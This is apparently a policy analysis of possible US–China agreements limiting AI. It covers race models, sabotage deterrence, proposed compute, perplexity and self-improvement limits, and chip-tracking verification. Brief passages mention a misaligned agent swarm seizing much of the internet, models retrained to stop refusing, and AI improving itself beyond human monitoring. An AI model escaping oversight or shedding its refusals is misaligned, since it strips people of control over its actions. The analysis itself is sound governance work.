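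Detection also has to come early. Suppose the cheating power gains enough before it is discovered to end up with 3 instead of 2. Cheating then yields 4 − *q* on average, and complying never yields more, even when detection is certain.

### When one country is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a fuller model in which a leader and a laggard each either pause work on superintelligence to make it safe or race to build it. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the result, which hurts both countries. When its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too if

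C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

*C* is the harm from losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *P* is the country's chance of winning if both pause. *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, set at 0.85. *B* is the boost from racing, which is 1.5 when the countries have a fairly clear idea of what building superintelligence takes.

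If the winner takes everything, two equal countries should both be willing to pause once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of winning. For a laggard with a 10% chance of winning, that ratio must reach 3.7. A leader with a 90% chance will pause at any ratio if the laggard also pauses. Once the ratio reaches about 1, the leader will pause even if the laggard races, so at a ratio of 2 the leader pauses and the laggard keeps going. The threshold for equal countries falls to 0.8 when the prize, *W*, is reduced to 0.7.

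By this logic, the United States should be keener to pause than China, but its government isn't, most likely because it rates the danger much lower. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing scientists' warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. But recent statements by heads of government, who would sign any agreement, suggest the opposite. The model also assumes that both countries know the cost and that the race ends when one of them wins. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also found that adding shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

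### The American case for staying ahead

Treasury Secretary Bessent said in June 2026 that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us," ranking this above concerns about safety and jobs (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also said that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead. On this view, a limit that narrowed the US lead would also remove China's reason to negotiate.

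Trump made the same case to the United Nations on 22 September. "Whoever wins SI, whoever wins super intelligence, wins," he said (RedState, *Trump*, 2026). He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said the Justice Department would monitor it. He also vowed to encourage AI rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). After meeting Xi that week, Trump said China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*.

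Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the leader in an AI race could use part of its lead for safety work. With a nine-month lead, for example, American developers could devote three months to safety and still be six months ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly and that Washington would want to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner's argument would be more convincing if the US government had said in advance what would make it slow down.

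American officials also worry about making a bad deal. Many in Washington now believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cyber negotiations put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times describes a fear that Beijing would again present itself as the weaker party and win concessions.

The United States also has reasons to accept limits. The same newspaper reports that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade the administration, which had shown little interest in AI talks, to explore an emergency channel in May 2026. A large lead can also be dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if the United States alone were about to have AI that outperforms people at most mental work, frightened adversaries might start a war to stop it. The paper considers ways to reassure them, including diplomacy and writing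 respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave.

Trump's position is more flexible than his slogans suggest. In September he rejected the industry's calls for a slowdown but said that authorities "can put guardrails" on new technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. In November he told leaders at the APEC summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, CNA reports. He seems to object more to an international authority than to a deal with Xi.

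### Why Beijing suspects a trap

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned quickly to export controls. A government that has just lost access to a rival's best chips has some reason to suspect a trap when that rival next asks for restraint.

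In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), China's foreign ministry objected to such threat narratives and called for "open and inclusive development". The state-backed Global Times went further and called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI technology to China. He wanted all developers to slow down but also wanted the United States to stay ahead, which gave Chinese readers reason to connect the two.

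Trump told Nvidia's chief executive the same week that the safety fears were a "hoax" and that people spreading them were helping those who wanted AI stopped, possibly including China. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which reports the conversation, adds that Chinese AI executives have generally not advocated slowing down for safety. Each government thus suspected that calls for a slowdown served the other country.

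Both suspicions can be correct, because different limits favour different countries. Suppose the United States has 10 million advanced chips and China has 2 million. A freeze at present numbers would preserve a five-to-one American advantage. A common ceiling of 5 million would make the United States give up half its chips and let China more than double its stock. Negotiators who agreed they wanted a limit would still have to choose between these two or find a compromise.

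China's interest in limits also depends on what it is trying to build. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and cite research that traces that claim mostly to American sources, including technology companies that gain from it. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says that China sees several races and concentrates on putting AI into factories, robots and the rest of the economy. If that is right, China would give up little by accepting a ban on superintelligence, but a ceiling on chips could hold back its plans, because factories need computing power too.

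Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and attended the Geneva talks, doubts that China has chosen to be behind. He told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of Chinese AI laboratories have complained of too little computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. Chinese laboratories are also short of money. In May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion each. These laboratories might race if they had more chips and money, so China's present behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do then.

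Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement harder, according to VOA. The model of leader and laggard partly supports him, because a country with almost no chance of winning gives up little by stopping. But such a country also has more to gain from cutting corners, since it would probably lose a careful race.

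### Russia's interest

Most arguments about Russia's interest in AI limits come from outside analysts rather than Russian officials. Russia is unlikely to win a race for the best models, so a ceiling on frontier training would constrain it much less than it would constrain the United States or China. Russia also has a lot to lose if another country wins. Its standing as a great power depends heavily on nuclear weapons, and AI that could find submarines and mobile missiles would make those weapons less useful. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, and that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

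Limits on AI in nuclear command could be less attractive to Moscow than to the other two powers. The Soviet Union built a system, called the "dead hand", that could help launch a retaliatory strike even after an attack had killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A Russian government that feared a surprise attack might want more automation even if the other two powers were promising to reduce theirs.

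### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that cannot persuade a rival to stop might threaten to disable the rival's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they would disable a rival's project before it could give the rival overwhelming power. The rival would not start the project because it would expect this response.

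The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. AI that helps human researchers would not count. That distinction may be hard to apply to a laboratory where AI writes the code, runs the experiments and interprets the results while a person approves each plan.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks and tampering with models, and in extreme cases destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Each side would need to see enough of the other's work and have the means to disrupt it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, those means exist today, because frontier training needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

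To keep the standoff stable, governments would have to tell each other which steps they would take and when, and avoid heavily defending their AI projects against attack. Leaving projects exposed conflicts with their other goals, because a developer that lets a rival's hackers reach its training runs is probably also letting them reach its model weights. Anthropic recently delayed a new model partly to protect its weights better.

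Governments have sabotaged weapons programmes before. The Allies attacked Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's. Neither target had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are poor evidence of what would happen between the United States and China.

#### Could a government tell when to strike?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but a better algorithm may not be. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Watching closely enough to avoid such mistakes also means spying, which the target may see as an attempt to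 steal its research.

These errors could start a conflict. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. Even a good warning system would produce many such mistakes if real attempts were rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a real attempt in any year, and analysts would detect 90% of attempts but raise a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Only about 27% of their warnings would be correct. A government that feared its rival was about to act on a false warning might strike first.

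Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections and agreed warning steps to reduce the problem. They say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that governments could choose an earlier trigger if it went faster. The trigger also doesn't have to be exact, since American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly where the line is.

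The point about ambiguity is fair, but a recursion happens inside a rival's computers, so it would not be obvious to everyone the way a power cut is. As the rest of the reply describes it, MAIM depends on much of the same monitoring that an arms control agreement would need.

#### Would the threat work, and would it stay limited?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it. If the two losses are about the same, the state may as well race and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that early, mild sabotage could push it towards safer methods. These pressures would slow a race, but a state convinced that winning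 meant permanent dominance might race anyway.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence works because retaliation is reliable and everyone can tell who fired, whereas a government may not know who corrupted its training run. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of losing the project deters a state no matter who causes the loss. But it would matter a great deal after an attack if a nuclear power blamed the wrong country.

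Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China taking that risk to stop what looks like harmless civilian work. But they think either might take it if the other's AI were obviously and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat of a strike therefore becomes more believable as a strike becomes more urgent and leaders have less time to talk.

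*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A president who considers the danger a hoax may not realise that his country's research looks like an attack to another country. The paper also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous projects smaller and harder to find. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, and want it to hold for some years while states build a system they can verify.

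Rehman's co-authors Mazarr and Mueller, both of the think tank RAND, would rather make losing the race less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient. In the second table, a country that shows restraint alone gets −1. If stronger defences raised that to 1, restraint would be the best choice whatever the other country did. Either government could improve its defences without the other's permission, but nobody knows whether any defence would be good enough against superintelligence.

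### Obstacles at home

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but in 1999 it voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning nuclear tests. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but an AI treaty would still need votes from both parties.

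Presidents have other ways to make an agreement. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses, and a political pledge needs no vote at all. But a 1961 law prevents a president from agreeing to limit American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a ceiling on training compute would count, because most AI chips are not weapons. If it did, the new Democratic majorities could matter more for an agreement approved like the 1972 freeze than for a treaty.

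William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects US-China relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Guo Shan, the economist who thought AI safety talks had become less likely, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. Beijing regards Trump as a check on harder-line officials, according to Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit. That gives Xi a reason to reach a deal while Trump is in office, but he also has reason to discount Trump's promises because a successor could drop them in January 2029.

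Elections also encourage short-term thinking. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single decision-maker, whereas an American president also has to keep a party in power. A ceiling on training would impose immediate costs on companies and investors, while its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster. Voters may accept a ceiling more readily than politicians assume. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

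Technology companies have lobbied hard for the idea of a race with China, according to Rendall and colleagues. Yet when several of their leaders asked in September 2026 for a slower pace, Trump refused. Xi does not face a competitive election or a hostile legislature, but his government has promoted AI as a source of economic growth and national power, so he too would have to give up something he has promised if he accepted limits.

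## What restrictions have been proposed?

Researchers and AI executives have proposed limits ranging from keeping AI agents out of nuclear command networks to stopping the training of more capable models worldwide. Most would bind AI companies but not weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would also bind governments, but it has very little political support.

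### Nuclear command

Nuclear command systems are the sensors, communications networks and staff through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. The 2024 pledge on human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. One possible addition would bar AI from recommending a launch, and another would forbid each country to send AI agents into the other's command networks. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that experts have discussed limits on AI in nuclear command, but that governments have not yet agreed on them. Neither rule therefore has official wording.

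A ban on launch recommendations by AI would be hard to draft. Warning software already sorts radar and satellite signals, so the ban would have to distinguish programs that filter out false echoes from programs that alert an officer to an attack. Rival governments are also unlikely to let each other inspect this software to check compliance.

A ban on intrusions defines a violation more clearly, because an agent would break it by entering the network, whatever it did there. In 2021, American and Chinese experts from the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies jointly examined the danger that a hacker who broke in only to spy could look like one preparing an attack. The main objection is that some satellites and cables carry orders for both nuclear and conventional forces, so commanders might have to leave useful wartime targets alone. Spies would also lose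 a place to look for signs of an attack.

Both rules would apply directly to armed forces and intelligence agencies. They would do nothing about AI in weapons design.

### AI help with biological weapons

Before the September 2026 summit, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he hoped Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026). This is the least ambitious of four levels of cooperation with China that he has proposed. The most ambitious is a full pause in AI development, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*

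The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids their weapons laboratories to make biological weapons. A ban on using AI to make them would therefore mostly add duties for companies, which would have to block dangerous requests. If badly worded, it could outlaw safety tests in which testers ask a model the questions a weapons developer might ask. The ban would need an exemption for testing and defensive research, but a state could use that exemption to conceal a weapons programme.

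A Plebe's Site objects that the United States could not detect a violation before someone used the weapon, since AI work behind firewalls is much less visible than a nuclear test. This is a serious problem for secret state programmes but less so for commercial models, because either government could open an ordinary account and check whether the other country's models answer dangerous questions.

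Chinese and Western scientists have proposed a wider ban. In March 2024, a group that included the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. They said no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. In July 2025, participants in the same series of dialogues met in Shanghai and called for red lines that governments could verify.

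These red lines apply to what a system can do, regardless of who owns it, so they would also cover a weapons laboratory's model. Developers may already have crossed the red line on cyberattacks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every run without human help, and the rule, read strictly, could require OpenAI to withdraw it.

### Keeping dangerous models from other states and groups

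A joint non-proliferation rule would require the United States and China to agree on tests for dangerous abilities and forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that failed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed guarding such weights, and Treasury Secretary Bessent wants the new dialogue to keep powerful models from non-state actors. The September summit texts contain no rule on open-weight models.

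China would probably have to change its laws. Zhao explains that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. Some of these companies must complete security assessments and file documents before launch. Publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service, so a developer could face fewer duties for releasing a model worldwide than for running a chatbot in Shanghai. The United States also has a gap, because in November 2026 it removed its specific export control on the weights of the best American models.

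The tests would have to cover altered versions of a model as well as the version its developer plans to publish. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, so testers would have to do this themselves before measuring what it can do.

The strongest objection is that the rule would deprive other countries of models they can run without American or Chinese permission. A developer in a third country could publish a comparable model, so the two powers would eventually have to bring other countries under the rule or punish them. As training gets cheaper, more developers would be able to build models that fail the tests.

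Neither government would have to give up a model it uses in its own weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies. That makes the rule easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it also means the rule would not restrain what they do to each other.

### Testing and outside evaluators

The next level of Amodei's plan for China would require developers to test powerful models for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend. A rule that takes effect at release would not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the three unreleased models in Anthropic's published record, or those of weapons laboratories, which have no reason to release them.

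*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for every frontier AI company to embed a team of outside evaluators with access similar to that of its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models before release as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI later made a similar commitment.

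"Employee-like" access has been less complete than the phrase suggests. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that companies withhold some access to protect their intellectual property. He supports mandatory testing and audits, but wants Dario Amodei to explain what would happen to a company that fails them.

Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, but according to Zhao, current rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory while it develops a model. For a joint scheme, the two governments would also have to agree on who appoints the evaluators. Beijing would probably see an American evaluator at DeepSeek as a spy, as would Washington a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic. Each government could appoint its own evaluators and share their conclusions, but each would then have to rely on people its rival had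 chosen.

Amodei's evaluators would work in frontier AI companies, not in state weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies. They might still learn that a company was training a model for its government, and a treaty would have to specify whether they could report this.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

The third level for China is a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes speed limits one of five principles for American law. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successors, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on new models that advance the frontier, except for safety work.

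If an AI system could build its successor in 30 days, a company with no required waiting period between generations could go through about 12 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would cut this to eight, and a 90-day wait to three. But a waiting period does not limit how much each generation can improve, so a developer could respond by making fewer, larger improvements.

Amodei compares an agreement with China on such a limit to SALT. The most serious objection to a speed limit between rivals, raised by The New Indian Express, is that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has no answer to officials who abuse their power to stop AI, and that costly rules would protect the companies already at the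 frontier.

Amodei wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years to make room for negotiations, according to The Indian Express. But he also warns that a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, and that AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. If he is right about the danger, a deal with China in three years could come too late, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

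The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's broader preference for starting with democratic countries. It argues that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their government's alliances, so rules that cover only a closed group of states cannot contain the risk.

Amodei's legislation is aimed at AI developers. He has said a speed limit with China would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives to move ahead. If armed forces could ignore the waiting period, a government that wanted faster progress could move the work into a classified project.

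### A limit measured by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests.

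OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure eight days earlier. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Log-perplexity, L, averages how badly it did over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 50% would score about 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. OpenAI began to get groundbreaking results in mathematics from a model that scored about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

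A perplexity limit would stay effective longer than a ceiling on training compute, because a more efficient training method should improve a model's perplexity score even if it uses no extra compute. The limit could also apply before anyone knew which dangerous abilities to test for.

The score's biggest weakness is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

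Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made a similar criticism on 4 December. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A developer at the limit could stop improving the model's predictions and use its compute for reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan still offered to work with other companies on measurement.

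Comparing laboratories is also difficult. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code, which it is unlikely to want to share with a Chinese rival, and a developer that had the test text could train on it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief thinks laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, while Google DeepMind researchers warn that a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki acknowledges the comparison problem and adds that nobody knows the lowest score a model can reach, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements will represent larger jumps in ability.

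Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date. He suggests that one possible milestone is a better way to monitor models' reasoning. However, International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. For now, perplexity would work better as a warning sign that developers share than as the unit for limits in a treaty.

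The limits would bind frontier developers. They would indirectly affect intelligence agencies that buy commercial models, but not a state laboratory that trained its own. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) had earlier called for an international body that could slow frontier development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could in principle oversee governments too. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a different international body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, in July 2025, but its main purpose is to share AI and coordinate rules, not to limit what states build.

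### Ceilings on training compute

The highest proposed compute ceiling is at least a million times the lowest. According to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons and sets the ceiling at 10^21 operations. The review also lists proposals for 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight more recent schemes. Two would ban training only above 10^27, and four focus on verification without specifying a ceiling.

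The highest of these ceilings is a million times the lowest. A ban on training above 10^27 operations would not affect most of the Claude models released in 2026, which each took fewer than 10^26, while one set at 10^24 would have stopped DeepSeek from training R1, which took about four times that many by the estimate MIRI uses.

MIRI's researchers have written the most detailed draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that any country could join. The draft sets these limits:

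| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 operations but below the bans | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing at the site |
| Training below 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Clusters with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

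The limit on cluster size is meant to stop anyone from secretly reaching the training ceiling of 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to reach it. But they could reach the smaller limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks, so a group that already had a capable model could break that rule with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

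Developers would have to hand over their training code and give inspectors supervised access to their data before any training run above 10^22 operations. Inspectors from either country could refuse approval, so China and the United States could each block many of the other's training runs, including fairly small ones. The two governments would form an executive council, and each could block changes to the rules. In an emergency, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the council agreed to it.

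Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

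Supporters of the draft point to earlier arms control, such as a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The exact number left less room for argument. But unlike a kiloton limit, a compute ceiling gets weaker as scientists learn more.

Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades, and acknowledge that it would end the American lead, hurt AI companies, expose sensitive information and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt. A government that thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to agree, and Trump has called such fears a hoax. The researchers say the political will for a halt does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

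Unlike the corporate proposals, this one would apply to weapons laboratories. Each government would promise not to conduct banned training itself and to stop companies from doing so, and the article on training has no military exemption. The draft also counts every supercomputer as a cluster that needs monitoring. The US Energy Department simulates nuclear warheads on supercomputers, so Chinese inspectors could ask for access to some of the most secret computers in the United States.

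Even this draft would allow many military uses of AI. It lets people keep using existing models, so an intelligence agency could still process stolen files, and a weapons engineer could still work on simulation code, with the models they had when the treaty took effect. The ceiling would mainly prevent them from getting much better tools.

### Exempting armed forces and spies

Governments usually leave their armed forces out of AI rules. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, excludes national defence and lets countries exempt work that protects national security. A similar exemption would make a compute ceiling ineffective. Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips and exempts 5% of them for military use. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of full speed, the exempt chips could reach MIRI's ceiling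 of 10^24 operations in less than an hour and a half.

A compromise would let armed forces and intelligence agencies use any permitted model in secret, but hold their training runs to the same ceiling as everyone else's. The two governments would then have to reveal where their large military computers are, though not necessarily what they use them for.

| Proposal | What it limits | Parties | Military and intelligence bodies | Inspection needed |
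|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command rules | AI launch advice, or intrusions into command networks | Nuclear powers, starting with the United States and China | Covered directly | Very intrusive for launch advice; victims may detect intrusions |
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons (Amodei) | One use of AI | United States and China | Covered if the ban binds states; defensive research probably exempt | Outside tests for commercial models; close inspection for state laboratories |
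| Joint rules on open-weight models | Publication of dangerous models | United States and China first, then other producers | Own use exempt | Tests before publication |
| Testing and embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Release of untested models and unsafe development | Companies, with governments agreeing on standards | Not covered | Continuing access inside companies |
| Speed limit (Amodei) | Use of new models to build their successors | American developers first, then China | Not covered unless a treaty adds them | Access to development records and computers |
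| Evolving limits (Altman and Brockman) | Ability, measured mainly by perplexity | Frontier developers | Not covered, though agencies would buy limited models | Access to models and a shared test |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Training compute, large clusters and some research | United States and China, then as many states as possible | Covered by the training ban | Inspectors at data centres, chip tracking and interviews with researchers |

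## Could each side check that the other complied?

The United States and China could check a limit on very large training runs fairly well if each let the other's inspectors into its data centres, because such a run takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. They have no good way to check a ban on using AI to design weapons or analyse intelligence, since a weapons laboratory can run a trained model on two servers in a locked room.

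### The chips and power behind a training run

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H200. A developer that wants to complete 10^26 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 megawatts. Smaller runs need proportionately less.

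| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

The site with 29,000 chips could also finish a run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, in a day. An inspector who visited once a month would probably miss it. Enforcing a low ceiling therefore requires continuous monitoring, even at known sites.

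### Finding and counting the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that analysts can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts in satellite images, because sites of that size need cooling plants that look out of place on a small building. This estimate is based on one computer program, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are also hard to identify from electricity records, because there are many more of them and many ordinary businesses use as much power. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

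A site drawing 40 megawatts should stand out, while one drawing 0.4 megawatts could pass for an office building. If a 12-metre shipping container holds 100 chips, a developer could fit the chips for a run of 10^24 operations into three containers. A government trying to hide a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A state could divide a training run among several smaller sites, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a study for MIRI, recommends tracking chips rather than buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. Officials could register each chip as it left the factory, and its owner would report every move or sale. Inspectors would then visit the declared data centres, check a random sample of chips and leave cameras behind. If an operator had secretly removed 290 of its 29,000 chips, an inspector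 who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The registry would start with a large gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. In the worst case, a million hidden chips would be enough for 34 clusters of 29,000 chips, or more than 3,000 clusters of 290. Delay would make the gap more dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a secret project reaches the frontier sooner if computing power grows during a pause.

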